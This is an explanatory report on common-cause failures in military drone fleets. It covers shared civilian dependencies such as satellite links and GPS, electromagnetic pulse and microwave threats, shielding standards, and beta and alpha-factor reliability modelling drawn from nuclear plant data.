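# Common-mode dependency failures in military autonomous systems

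## What military autonomous systems need from civilian suppliers

A military autonomous system is a machine, such as a drone aircraft or a robot boat, that does at least part of its task without continuous human control. It still needs electricity, fuel, a satellite link, a positioning signal, software and computing, and civilian companies build and run much of this. Each of these is a dependency, meaning a service or supply from outside the machine that it needs to do its task.

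Dependencies matter most when many machines share them. If every boat in a fleet reaches its operators through the same satellite network, one fault in that network can stop all the boats at once, even though nothing on board has broken. The failure of several units from one shared cause is called a common-mode failure or, more often among safety engineers, a common-cause failure. Protecting each machine separately does not prevent it. A metal enclosure can keep an electromagnetic pulse out of a boat's electronics, but it cannot restore a network that has failed elsewhere.

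### One mission, from fuelling to return

The small drone boats that the US Navy is buying show how many outside services these systems need. Saronic, a company in Austin, Texas, makes one of them, the 24-foot Corsair. In January 2026 it ran eight Corsairs day and night for six days, more than 70 nautical miles offshore. The company's account, published by Marine Link as *Saronic Completes Multi-Day Corsair Deployment with 24/7 Operations* (2026), covers most stages of a mission. Because Saronic is describing its own product, the account is a better guide to what the boats need than to how well they perform.

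The Corsair runs on diesel and carries its fuel with it when it leaves the pier. In one part of the trial, a boat held its position for five days, managing its own power use and starting the engine only to move back after drifting. Mains electricity matters more to the people ashore, who need it for fuel pumps, workshops and the operations centre.

The boat also needs a data link. At 70 nautical miles it is below the horizon and out of reach of an ordinary line-of-sight radio on the coast, so commands and video have to go by satellite or through a relay. Saronic's operators worked partly from support craft and partly from a centre on land. BlackSea Technologies of Maryland makes the US Navy's other main small boat, the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), whose operators can sit at a remote station anywhere in the world, according to the State of Maryland. The links are commercial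 products. Boats from both makers use Starlink, SpaceX's satellite broadband service, and the Navy's tests have also relied on Silvus radios and a Viasat network system, according to Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026).

The boat also needs to know its position, which it normally gets from GPS or another satellite navigation system. The US government runs GPS through the Space Force, which relies on commercial firms to launch the satellites. Marine Link reported that the Space Force had moved an upcoming GPS launch to a SpaceX rocket, the fourth such switch, after a fault in a competitor's rocket.

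Onboard computers turn all this into steering. The GARC carries enclosures of communications and computing equipment, and the Navy is developing both government and industry software to drive the boats, according to the U.S. Navy's *Small Unmanned Surface Vehicles (sUSV) Family of Systems (FoS)* (2025). The software may come from a different company than the hull. Dawn (2025) reported in August 2025 that the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology had indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with L3Harris, whose autonomy software controlled some of the test boats. A pause like this could cut off software updates to a boat in perfect working order.

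After a mission, a crew recovers the boat, replaces worn parts and copies the camera recordings. The eight Corsairs brought back about 500 hours of footage, or 17 terabytes. Saronic's engineers also kept a few dozen scenes from crowded waterways, which they can recreate digitally to test every later software release. This work needs large computers, which the military often rents. Domino Data Lab supplies the US Navy with a system for retraining the AI models on its underwater drones, and runs that system in Amazon's cloud for government customers. The improved software then goes back onto the machines for the next mission.

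### How long a boat can work without each service

A boat can do without some of these services for months and without others for only a few seconds.

Loss of the data link takes effect sooner than loss of any other civilian supply. ArduPilot is open-source autopilot software that hobbyists, researchers and companies use on small craft. Its version for boats and ground vehicles checks for a regular "heartbeat" message from the control station. ArduPilot's *Failsafes* explains that, by default, the autopilot reacts after five seconds without one. It then carries out its lost-link behaviour, a response programmed before launch, which can be to hold position, return home or continue on a planned route. Losing the link ends the mission for a boat that an operator was steering by hand, but a boat on a planned route may be able to continue. Military boats may well use other settings, but their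 designers still have to choose how long the autopilot waits.

Losing the navigation signal causes harm more gradually. ArduPilot's software for aircraft switches to dead reckoning after 20 seconds without GPS, according to ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function*. Dead reckoning estimates the present position from the last known one and the movement since, so its errors grow with time. *GNSS-free quantum gravity-aided navigation and fine-scale marine surveying* (Everitt, White and colleagues, 2026) reports how fast they grew in a test at sea. A navigation-grade inertial system, which tracks motion with gyroscopes and accelerometers, travelled 83 km on a 29-metre vessel without satellite navigation. After about six hours, its position estimate was off by about 26 km and, plotted on a map, showed the vessel running aground. A small, cheap boat is likely to carry a less accurate instrument, so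 its position estimate would drift sooner.

The GARC holds about 617 litres of diesel. Militarnyi's *US Deploys GARC Naval Drones in Middle East* gives its range as 1,296 km at 40.7 km/h or 2,963 km at 9.3 km/h, so a full tank lasts about 32 hours at the higher speed or about 13 days at the lower one.

For the slower services there are hardly any direct figures, and the table marks its estimates as illustrative.

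| Service lost | How long the boat can go on working | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Data link | Seconds if an operator is steering; much longer on a planned route | Five-second default in ArduPilot |
| Navigation signal | Hours, with growing error | 26 km error after about six hours, Everitt and colleagues |
| Fuel supply | About 32 hours at cruising speed, about 13 days at slow speed, from a full tank | Calculated from figures in Militarnyi |
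| Mains power on shore | Hours to days, while the shore station's generators have fuel | Illustrative |
| Computing on shore | Seconds if the control software runs there; weeks if it only retrains models | Illustrative |
| Software and model updates | Weeks to months, or until the surroundings change | Illustrative |
| Spare parts and servicing | Weeks to about three months | Illustrative; the Saildrone Voyager, a wind-driven drone boat, serves up to 100 days at a stretch, according to the U.S. Navy |

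Each row covers the loss of one service while the others keep working. Losing two together can be much worse than a reader would expect from either figure. A boat that has lost its link can usually return home, but only if it knows where it is. If it also loses the navigation signal, it can do little more than stop and wait.

### Shared causes and chains of failure

The usual protection against failure is redundancy, which means having more than one unit that can do the same job. A boat with two satellite terminals can lose one and stay connected. But if both terminals use the same network, that network is still a single point of failure, an element whose loss stops the whole system. Similarly, sending twenty-four boats instead of one protects against a broken engine or a collision, but not against the loss of something all twenty-four use. This happened in August 2025, when a worldwide Starlink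 outage left two dozen of the Navy's drone boats adrift off California.

A cascading failure spreads in sequence from one system to others that depend on it. *Modelling Interdependencies between the Electricity and Information Infrastructures* (Laprie, Kanoun and Kaâniche, 2008) gives an example from November 2006, when the shutdown of a single high-voltage line in Germany led to power failures in France, Italy and several other countries, as far away as Morocco. About ten million customers lost electricity. Each failure put more strain on the connected systems that were still working, so the outages spread without any one cause striking all those places.

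A cascade needs a path from one component to the next, so an operator who disconnects part of the system in time can save the rest. In August 2003, as Laprie and his co-authors note, monitoring software failed during a fault on power lines in North America, which kept operators from confining the fault before it spread across the grid. In a common-mode failure, there may be no path between the failed components. The boats off California did not disable one another, so moving them further apart would have changed nothing and only a different link would have helped.

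Common-mode failures and cascades can overlap, as Laprie and colleagues acknowledge, because a common cause can set off a cascade. The failure of the two dozen boats was a common-mode failure within the fleet, and it was also the second step of a cascade that began in the satellite network. Fleet designers will usually find it more useful to treat it as a common-mode failure, because the fleet's owner can choose what its boats share but can rarely repair the network.

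### What changes when the machine decides more for itself

A highly autonomous boat would have fewer of some of these problems and more of others.

How much a boat depends on its communications link varies with how operators ashore control it. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025), a paper on shore centres for autonomous ships, distinguishes three kinds of control. In direct control, an operator works the ship's functions; in tactical control, the operator influences the decisions of the ship's automation; and in strategic control, the operator instructs an entire fleet. Direct control needs an unbroken link with little delay, while strategic control could probably work with occasional short messages. Saronic says its boats intercepted other vessels by day and night under a simulated loss of communications, using internal navigation and passive sensors,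 but it gives no success rate.

Looser control also lets one person look after more machines. NIWC Atlantic, a US Navy engineering centre, reported a test in which a single operator managed several air, surface and underwater craft. This saves staff, but it also makes all those craft depend on the same console, building and power supply.

Autonomous systems that no longer receive data over a link have to carry maps and trained models on board, and these go out of date. Mine-hunting drones, for example, work underwater, where satellite navigation signals do not reach, and have to recognise mines using onboard models. A model trained on one country's mines may miss another's. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026) reported that retraining the Navy's models for new mines used to take up to six months and that Domino, which won a contract worth up to $99.7 million in April 2026, says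 it has cut this to days. Domino's chief operating officer said that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready to search for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz in a week, where it would once have taken a year. In an earlier statement, Domino Data Lab gave two weeks for retraining and another two for deployment. All these figures come from the supplier, and the Navy did not comment on them. The drone needs no live connection to Domino or Amazon while it is searching, but without those companies its models may not be updated to recognise the mines it has to find.

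Something similar happens with navigation. In the same sea trial, Everitt and colleagues also tested navigation without satellite signals, using an onboard sensor that measured small variations in gravity and matched them to a stored map. This cut the final error from 26 km to about 4 km, and for the first 70 km the vessel's estimated position stayed within roughly a nautical mile of its true position. However, the gravity map came from satellite measurements, and maps of this kind are less reliable near coasts. The vessel still depended on outside data, but it needed a map file once, before departure, instead of a continuous signal.

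Other substitutes reintroduce a live dependency. *AUSLUN* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that a drone boat without satellite navigation may be unable to find a distant vessel or approach it steadily. It uses a drone aircraft that hovers near the coast, works out its own position from its cameras and motion sensors, and guides the boat. The system measures the boat's distance over a data link. The boat no longer needs GPS, but it now depends on the aircraft and the link.

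Autonomy generally moves dependencies from the mission itself to the weeks before it. This helps against a short outage, but less against a faulty update or a bad map, which every boat in the fleet may already have on board when it sets out.

### The Defense Science Board's finding

The companies that deal directly with a navy have suppliers of their own. The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives independent advice to the US Secretary of Defense, examined this wider problem in *Department of Defense Dependencies on Critical Infrastructure* (2024) and published the study's executive summary that August.

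Its central finding is that the armed forces have become much more dependent on civilian infrastructure since the end of the Cold War. The Department of Defense outsourced services such as electricity, water and ground transport because this seemed cheaper, more efficient and more reliable. The companies that took over the work then outsourced parts of it themselves. The board calls the resulting infrastructure "increasingly fragile" and its interdependencies "difficult to unravel". A base commander may know the local electricity company well but have no idea which firms it depends on to operate.

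The study covered military bases in the United States and force projection, the movement of troops and supplies from there to a war overseas, not autonomous systems in particular. Its finding that dependence has grown is the judgement of a panel that heard briefings from officials, utilities and engineers over several years, and the summary does not quantify the growth. The finding applies to drone boats mainly through their support on shore, since a fuel depot or operations centre on a base uses the same civilian power, water and communications as the rest of the base.

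The board recommends that bases with critical missions work with their electricity companies to identify single points of failure in civilian infrastructure. It also recommends that each base buy its generators and their controllers from a single vendor. Using one vendor makes sense for maintenance and training, but it also means that a design fault in a controller could be present in every backup generator on the base.

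## What electromagnetic shielding protects and what it leaves exposed

An electromagnetic pulse is a short, intense burst of electric and magnetic fields that can drive damaging currents through wires and electronics. The most far-reaching kind comes from a nuclear weapon exploding high above the ground. It reaches everything within line of sight, so one explosion could hit every drone, charger and control station in a large region at almost the same moment. Engineers have known for decades how to shield a single machine or building from such a pulse with metal enclosures, filters and surge protection.

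### How the pulse gets into equipment

The pulse has three phases, which engineers call E1, E2 and E3. Each is slower than the one before, and the slower the phase, the longer a wire has to be to pick up much of it.

In the first phase, E1, gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons out of air molecules. Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them emit a sharp radio pulse. *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (Horton, 2019) gives the pulse's strength as 50,000 volts per metre at the worst place on the ground, with a rise time of 2.5 nanoseconds. (EPRI is the Electric Power Research Institute.) Light travels about 75 centimetres in 2.5 nanoseconds, so a wire of that length makes a good antenna for the fastest part of the pulse. The motor leads of a larger drone, a charging cable or the antenna cable on a boat could all carry a damaging voltage into the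 electronics.

E2 is far weaker, at about 100 volts per metre, and resembles a nearby lightning strike. Horton expects it not to harm the high-voltage transmission system, which already has lightning protection. It could do more harm to equipment whose surge protectors E1 has just destroyed.

E3 arises because the explosion disturbs Earth's magnetic field, and it can last for minutes. Its strength is only tens of volts per kilometre. At 40 volts per kilometre, for example, a 100 km power line would pick up 4,000 volts, while a one-metre drone would pick up 0.04 volts, far too little to matter.

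Those 4,000 volts are small compared with the line's normal voltage, but they hold nearly steady for many seconds, which drives a direct current through the transformers at each end. Transformers are designed for alternating current, and a direct current magnetises their iron cores too strongly in one direction. They then overheat and put an extra load on the grid. If this happens to many transformers at once, the voltage across a region can collapse.

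| Phase | Strength | Wires that pick it up | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 50,000 volts per metre | About a metre or more | Damaged electronics and insulation |
| E2 | 100 volts per metre | Hundreds of metres or more | Similar to nearby lightning |
| E3 | Tens of volts per kilometre | Many kilometres | Overheated transformers, voltage collapse |

Severe solar storms have much the same effect as E3 but lack the E1 that destroys small electronics. They also give some warning, because the cloud of particles takes one to three days to reach Earth (Stuckenberg, Woolsey and DeMaio, 2019, *Electromagnetic Defense Task Force (EDTF) 2.0*).

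### Enclosures, filters and antennas

A closed metal box keeps out a pulse because the field drives currents in the metal, and those currents produce an opposing field that largely cancels the pulse inside. Every gap and cable weakens this effect.

Shielding a command or communications site against electromagnetic pulse takes a lot of work. The public text of the US standard, MIL-STD-188-125-1, *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Protection for Ground-Based C4I Facilities* (Department of Defense, 1998), requires a continuous metal shell, normally of steel or copper, with every seam closed. People enter through two shielded doors, with an interlock that keeps at least one of them shut. Air and water come in through narrow metal tubes, and radio waves much longer than a tube's width die away inside it.

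Cables are harder to protect because a wire can carry the current straight through the wall. Engineers fit each incoming power wire with a surge arrester, which diverts the high voltage, and a filter, which lets the slow mains current pass and blocks the fast pulse. To test the pair, they inject 2,500 amperes outside, and no more than 10 may get through. The test for data cables is much stricter, with 5,000 amperes outside and no more than 0.1 inside. The standard therefore requires ordinary telephone and data lines to switch to optical fibre before they reach the wall, since glass fibre carries no electric current.

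In the same document, the tests for a cable depend partly on its exposed length. Engineers test power cables from outside the site with slower pulses as well as the fast one, and one of the slower pulses lasts more than 20 seconds. For cables within the site, they have to consider the slower pulses only if the exposed length is more than 200 metres. The fast test is milder for cables that have less than five metres exposed and connect only to small equipment.

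An antenna has to stay outside the shell, because metal that blocks the pulse also blocks the signals the antenna needs to receive. A filter can remove frequencies the radio does not use, but E1 covers a wide range that overlaps the bands of many radios. Designers also add limiters, which let weak signals through and cut off strong ones. The Department of Defense allows ten times as much current through a transmitter's antenna wire as through a receiver's, and notes that even this limit may be hard to meet. The flat terminals used for satellite broadband are particularly hard to protect because much of their electronics sits directly behind the antenna face, outside any metal box.

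Cameras and other optical sensors need openings too. A fine metal mesh or a thin conductive coating can cover a lens, though it degrades the image somewhat. A robot boat has room for a shielded equipment box with a few well-protected openings, but on a small quadcopter, the weight of the metal reduces flight time or payload.

### What US military standards require

MIL-STD-188-125-1 covers fixed sites on land. GlobalSpec, an online standards catalogue, lists revision A, dated 31 March 2021, as the active version. That revision apparently has controlled distribution, so the figures above come from the 1998 edition. A second part of the standard covers transportable ground systems, which could include a mobile drone control station. Its 1999 edition is still current, according to Standards.ie, an online standards shop.

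The revised standard for fixed sites also requires operators to retest the protection periodically for as long as the site is in use. A worn door seal or a badly fitted new cable can let the pulse in without affecting daily work, so staff may not notice the fault.

MIL-STD-461 applies to individual pieces of equipment, such as a radio or a flight computer. The current version, 461H, came out on 17 April 2026 and added no new requirements, according to In Compliance's *MIL-STD-461H*. The standard requires its electromagnetic pulse test, RS105, only for equipment that has a separate requirement to withstand a pulse. A drone's radio can therefore fully meet MIL-STD-461 without undergoing that test.

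MIL-STD-464 covers complete platforms, including vehicles, aircraft and ships. In Compliance's *MIL-STD-464D* dates the latest revision to 24 December 2020, and Document Center's *MIL-STD-464 Electromagnetic Environmental Effects Requirements for Systems* lists it as current. In this standard, "E3" means electromagnetic environmental effects, not the third phase of a pulse. Engineers may adapt the requirements to a particular system if they can justify the change, so a supplier's statement that a product meets military electromagnetic standards does not prove that it can withstand a pulse. A buyer who wants pulse-resistant drones has to write that into the contract and ask for the test results.

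### Microwave weapons against drone swarms

High-power microwave weapons can also disable many machines at once, over a much smaller area and without a nuclear explosion. They direct a beam of intense radio energy at drones, which disrupts or damages the electronics that keep them in the air. The US military is buying these weapons to defend against drones, but an opponent could use similar weapons against American drones.

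The best-documented example is Leonidas, which the US company Epirus demonstrated at Camp Atterbury, Indiana, on 26 August 2025. Epirus (2025) reported that Leonidas disabled all 61 drones flown that day, including a swarm of 49 with a single pulse. These are the maker's figures, but *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (Axios, 2025), from the only news outlet present, also described all 49 quadcopters going down at once. Epirus says that it arranged the event for spectators and that the site restricted the range, but it does not give the distance to the drones or say whether any were shielded. The demonstration is good evidence that one pulse can bring down dozens of drones, but it does not establish how well the weapon would work at long range or against hardened drones.

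A smaller demonstration followed in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, where a US Army prototype based on Leonidas brought down all 12 drones in a swarm, according to Scoles (2026), in *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms*. Lockheed Martin says its drone-carried microwave weapon can disable more than 50 drones in one mission, according to UAS Magazine's *Lockheed Martin unveils reusable high-power microwave drone interceptor at Farnborough* (July 2026). The company made this claim when launching the product and was still planning further tests.

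A year-long trial at US bases may produce more useful figures. *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (Scanlon, 2026) reported in October that the Pentagon had chosen Leonidas and three lasers for the trial. Service members will operate and maintain the weapons while the military records performance and cost. The main selling point is the low price of each shot, but Brigadier General Matt Ross, who directs the task force running the trial, said he was sceptical of judging the weapons on that alone.

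How the beam was aimed may be the most important detail for the owner of a drone fleet. In one of Epirus's flights, three drones approached from each side, and the operators had to disable one group before turning the beam on the other. In another, they brought down one of two drones flying close together and left the other in the air. The number of drones that fail together depends largely on how many are in the beam, so spreading them out should help.

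Diversity means doing the same job in different ways so that one cause is less likely to defeat them all. It is harder to achieve against electromagnetic pulses. A single pulse disabled both types of drone in the swarm of 49. A second model from another maker offers little protection if its electronics are just as exposed. Shielding would help more, but it has to suit the threat. Microwaves are shorter than most of the waves in a nuclear pulse and can get through smaller gaps, so a shielded box that has passed only a nuclear-pulse test may still let them in.

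### What a surviving drone still needs

Suppose a unit stores twenty battery-powered quadcopters in a well-shielded container, and all of them survive a nuclear pulse. A small quadcopter typically flies for about half an hour before it needs charging, and the charger stands outside the container and runs on mains or generator power. The control station has its own computer and an outdoor antenna. If the drones send their video by satellite, they also need a working terminal, the satellites, the satellite company's ground stations and the cables between them. The unit could be unable to use any of its undamaged drones after the first flight.

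A diesel boat such as the GARC would last longer, since it carries days' worth of fuel. If its electronics survived, it might complete a planned route without contact, but its operators could not give it new orders or see what it had found until someone restored the link.

The satellites could also fail. Radiation from Starfish Prime, an American nuclear test in space in 1962, disabled several satellites over the following months. Shielding on the boat or its control station would not protect the satellites.

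The Department of Defense standard for fixed sites requires each site to have its own hardened generators and to be able to carry out its mission "without reliance upon commercial electrical power sources". The same rules apply to every site along a communications chain, because losing one can bring down the whole network. The standard does not cover long-distance circuits between sites, but it warns that hardened circuits must be available where the mission needs them.

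A fleet that uses commercial satellite broadband depends on the company's ground stations and data centres, and a military standard binds the company only if a contract requires it. Hardening the boats and the naval base would not protect those facilities. Stuckenberg and his co-authors made the same point about the armed forces as a whole, describing them as "codependent on the same infrastructure" with civil society. Their report gives its main authors' opinions, not official policy, but the Defense Science Board later reached a similar view of military bases.

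### How much of the civilian grid would fail

Specialists disagree about how much of that civilian infrastructure a pulse would disable, and for how long.

The EMP Commission, a panel set up by the US Congress, took a gloomier view. It published an overview in 2004 and a longer study of civilian infrastructure, *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008). A summary on The Black Vault, an online document archive, describes possible "long-term, catastrophic consequence[s]". The commission's argument rests on society's dependence on electricity. A pulse would damage control electronics over a wide area at once, and it might also destroy large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace. Repair crews would need telephones, fuel and transport, which all need electricity.

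A three-year EPRI study reached a milder conclusion. It used pulse scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory and tested equipment in EPRI's own laboratories (EPRI, 2019). According to *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*, a briefing from the utilities' trade association, EEI, the study assumed a single burst and considered all three phases of the pulse together. Power Magazine reported that a pulse could significantly damage the grid's electronics and even cause a regional voltage collapse, but that the research did not support warnings of a nationwide blackout lasting months or years.

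Power companies have an interest in this question because they might have to pay for extra protection. EPRI's *Written Testimony* to the Senate states that its members account for about 90 per cent of the electricity generated and delivered in the United States. Their interest is a reason to examine the study's assumptions, but it does not make the laboratory results wrong.

The study's more serious limitation, which EPRI acknowledged, is that it examined only the transmission system, the high-voltage lines and substations that carry electricity over long distances. It left out power stations, local distribution and the other services a grid needs to restart. In EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them*, Horton said of a pulse, "It would hit everything," and added that EPRI did not want people to conclude it had solved the problem.

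Critics concentrated on these gaps. The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) praised EPRI's work but warned that the government would not achieve effective protection if it relied on the report's methods and conclusions. The task force, sponsored by the US Air Force, argued that transformers, power stations, communications and backup microgrids would remain vulnerable. The review came out of a meeting of nearly 200 specialists, according to OTH Journal's *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019), but not all of them necessarily endorsed it. In the task force's main report that year, Stuckenberg and his co-authors themselves wrote that there was little consensus on the extent of the damage.

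The commission's case also has weaknesses. The EMP Commission's *Executive Report on Assessing the Threat from EMP* (2018) admits that the panel could not complete everything Congress had asked of it, but expresses confidence in what it did publish. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2016), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, also warns of outages "over broad geographic areas for extended durations", but only as a general risk, without predicting how long they would last.

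The two sides disagree more about what would follow the first few minutes than about those minutes themselves. A voltage collapse may leave equipment intact, and if power stations, control systems and communications still work, operators may be able to restart a region within days. If many of these have failed, or large transformers have burned out, repairs could take months. EPRI has the better evidence on the transmission equipment it tested, but its study cannot rule out a long blackout caused by damage elsewhere.

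Even under EPRI's milder result, a drone base could lose mains power along with the rest of its region and have some of its own unprotected electronics damaged. A base with hardened generators and a week's fuel might get through the outage EPRI considers plausible, but its fuel would run out long before the end of the one the commission feared.

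## How a shared cause defeats redundancy

A second satellite link helps a boat only if it still works when the first one fails. To work out how much a backup helps, engineers need to estimate how many failures have a shared cause, most commonly with the beta-factor model.

### The beta-factor model

Suppose a boat carries two satellite terminals of the same type, each unavailable for a fraction q of the time. The beta factor, β, is the fraction of a component's failures whose cause fails the whole redundant group. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a lecture at the Norwegian engineering university NTNU, also interprets β as the probability that the cause was shared, given that one unit has failed.

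The boat can lose both terminals in two ways. Two separate faults can overlap, with probability ((1 − β)q)², or one shared cause can stop both, with probability βq. Both numbers are small, so adding them gives a good approximation:

P(both down) ≈ ((1 − β)q)² + βq

With q = 0.01, each terminal is down for about 88 hours a year. The other results follow from the formula.

| Terminals | Probability that none works | Time without a link per year |
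|---|---|---|
| One | 0.01 | 88 hours |
| Two, independent | 0.0001 | 53 minutes |
| Two, β = 0.05 | 0.00059 | 5.2 hours |
| Two, β = 0.2 | 0.0021 | 18 hours |
| Three, independent | 0.000001 | 32 seconds |
| Three, β = 0.05 | 0.0005 | 4.4 hours |

At β = 0.05, 95 per cent of failures still affect only one terminal, yet the boat spends almost six times as long without a link as it would if the terminals failed independently. A third terminal of the same kind cuts that time by less than an hour a year. It makes overlapping separate faults extremely rare but leaves βq at 0.0005, and adding more identical units cannot bring the risk below that.

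A β of 0.05 is an ordinary value. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety electronics, has a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions on matters such as physical separation, diversity and staff training. According to Rausand, the answers give a β between 0.005 and 0.05 for the computers in a safety system and between 0.01 and 0.1 for its sensors and valves. A β of 0.2 is above both ranges and would suit a pair of terminals with far more in common.

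The illustrative q of 0.01 is high by civil standards. *A Survey of Wireless Networks for Future Aerial COMmunications (FACOM)* (2021) reports that RTCA, a US aviation standards body, requires drone control links to be available more than 99.976 per cent of the time, which puts q below 0.00024. For two links that just meet this requirement, a β of 0.05 makes a double failure about 200 times as likely as it would be if the links failed independently. More reliable links reduce the total risk of a double failure, but shared causes then account for a larger share of it.

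Rausand also points out that the model keeps the total failure rate fixed, so when a designer removes a shared cause and lowers β, the calculated rate of independent failures goes up. In reality, that rate would stay the same and the total would fall. The error is small in this example. Cutting β from 0.2 to 0.05 gives 0.00059 in the model, and the correct figure would be about 0.00056.

### Twenty-four boats on one network

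The same floor applies to a fleet. If 24 boats each lost their link 1 per cent of the time, independently, the probability of losing all 24 links at once would be 0.01 to the power of 24, which is effectively zero. With β = 0.05, the probability is 0.0005, or more than four hours a year, and adding another hundred boats would not reduce it.

Average availability does not show this, because an average of 0.24 boats are out of contact at any moment whether they fail separately or together. But suppose a mission needs at least 20 of the 24 boats. If failures are independent, the probability of having too few is about four in a million. With β = 0.05, it is about 140 times higher, almost entirely because all 24 boats are sometimes out of contact at once.

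A β of 0.05 is probably too low for boats that all use one satellite network. If faults in the network itself caused half of each boat's time out of contact, β would be 0.5 and the whole fleet would be out of contact for about 44 hours a year.

### When only part of the group fails

In the beta-factor model, a failure affects either one unit or all of them. Real shared causes often don't fit this pattern. In Rausand's example, rising humidity in a room full of gas detectors makes every detector more likely to fail, but they may fail a long time apart. Salt water getting into a badly designed connector could affect a fleet of boats in the same way.

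A beta factor estimated from pairs of units doesn't determine how a larger group will fail. In *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, Lagos and Ávila (2026) compared repair policies under 31 failure models, all adjusted to have the same beta factor for any two components. These included lethal-shock models, in which a shared event destroys every component, and binomial failure rate models, in which each component has its own chance of surviving the event. A fleet commander could lose 24 boats under the first type of model and 12 under the second.

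The alpha-factor model handles partial failures by counting them. For a group of m components, n₁ is the number of recorded failure events that disabled one component, n₂ the number that disabled two, and so on. The alpha factor for k components is their share of all events:

αₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)

Suppose a navy records 100 failure events among pairs of terminals, of which 97 disabled one terminal and three disabled both. Then α₂ is 0.03. The corresponding β is higher because each joint event disables two terminals. Six of the 103 terminal failures were shared, so β is about 0.058.

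The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Common Cause Component Modeling and Treatment of Cross-Unit Common-Cause Failures* estimates how many generators are involved when emergency diesel generators in groups of four at nuclear plants start but then stop running. About 98.7 per cent of these failure events involve one generator, 0.7 per cent two, 0.5 per cent three and 0.15 per cent all four.

Estimating such small shares is difficult. *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) reworks an example with 36 failure events in a group of four components. Thirty-five events involved one component and one involved two. No event involved three or four, but such events are still possible, so analysts combine the counts with a prior, an estimate made before looking at the data. With the same data, one reasonable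 prior puts the share of events that disable all four components at 0.1 per cent, and another puts it at 2.5 per cent. The paper calls this variation "somewhat alarming" and recommends reporting a range instead of a single number.

### What nuclear plants have recorded

Few industries have collected as much public evidence on common-mode failures as nuclear power. US plants report equipment failures to an industry institute, and Idaho National Laboratory searches those reports and the plants' reports on notable events for shared causes. The NRC counted 341 common-mode events from 1989 to 2021. Only 74 clearly disabled every component in the group, so the beta-factor model, which assumes that a shared cause disables them all, fits about a fifth of the events.

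The laboratory has also divided the alpha factors by cause. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, developed this approach at the University of Maryland, and Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors*, report the latest estimates. The nuclear industry had objected that when inspectors already know why a pump failed, they should not judge the risk to the other pumps from failures with unrelated causes. The causal alpha-factor model therefore calculates a separate share for each cause i:

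αₖ,ᵢ = nₖ,ᵢ / nₜ,ᵢ

Here nₖ,ᵢ is the number of events in which cause i disabled k components, and nₜ,ᵢ is the total number of failure events from that cause. The average of the results, weighted by how common each cause is, equals the ordinary alpha factor.

| Cause group | Examples | Prior for joint failures, compared with the generic one |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Electromagnetic interference, fire, debris, extreme temperature | Two to three times as high |
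| Design | Design, manufacturing and installation errors | 40–80 per cent higher |
| Human | Poor maintenance, faulty procedures | Up to 25 per cent lower |
| Component | Wear, corrosion, drifting settings | About 50 per cent lower |
| Other | Failure of another component, unknown causes | About 80 per cent lower |

For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, the generic estimate is that 1.07 per cent of failure events disable two pumps, but for environmental causes the estimate is 3.47 per cent. The difference makes sense because a flood reaches every pump in the room, while a worn bearing usually affects only one.

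Specialists disagree about how far to trust the causal figures. In *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications*, Bäckström, He and colleagues (2026), who work for a company that makes risk-analysis software, consider the cause records in the US database too thin to support the model. Ma and colleagues derived figures from those records but recommend a different set, with priors for each type of component, because the causal estimates mix data from dissimilar equipment. The order of the five groups is probably more reliable than the exact multiples.

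The component-specific results also show the effect of a shared environment. The priors for strainers, which keep debris out of cooling water, are two to three times the generic ones, while those for pumps and generators are 40 to 70 per cent below the generic ones. Debris or ice in the water can clog neighbouring strainers together, even when they are in good condition.

There are also fewer and fewer events to learn from. Ma and colleagues list 164 common-mode events in 1997–2001 and 13 in 2017–2020, so the annual rate fell by about 90%, from 32.8 to 3.3. Events that disabled a whole group fell from 25 to two. This is good for the plants, but it means future estimates will depend more heavily on priors.

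### Known services and residual causes

The beta factor is best kept for shared causes that engineers cannot list one by one. The failure of a known shared service belongs in the system model as a separate event with its own probability, for example in a fault tree (a diagram that traces an unwanted event to its causes). Rausand calls this explicit modelling and recommends it for power failures, shared equipment and storms.

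Ma and colleagues make the same distinction for the digital controls that nuclear plants are now adopting. They call a common-mode failure internal when the same bug makes redundant copies of a control program fail together, and external when one control system fails and stops several pumps and valves that depend on it. They argue that an external failure is an ordinary dependency that analysts should write directly into the system model.

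In a boat fleet, the satellite network, GPS and the fuel depot are known services. The residual causes include a bad batch of antennas or a technician who fitted every terminal wrongly. A β taken from a checklist for industrial electronics may be a fair starting point for the antennas, but it can't be used to estimate how often a satellite network goes down. An analyst who used it for both would leave out satellite outages, the largest shared cause. Counting the same cause twice is also a mistake. The NRC found that some of its plant models overestimated the risk because they placed the same generators in several overlapping groups.

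A shared cause can affect equipment that looks diverse. In 1998, the packing that seals the pump shafts failed in both motor-driven and turbine-driven pumps at one US plant, because both types contained the same weak part. Two drones from competing manufacturers could likewise contain the same radio chip. The NRC advises against modelling such cases in detail, because so few have occurred that any estimate would be mostly guesswork, but it wants analysts to treat them as an uncertainty.

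### Borrowing the numbers for drone fleets

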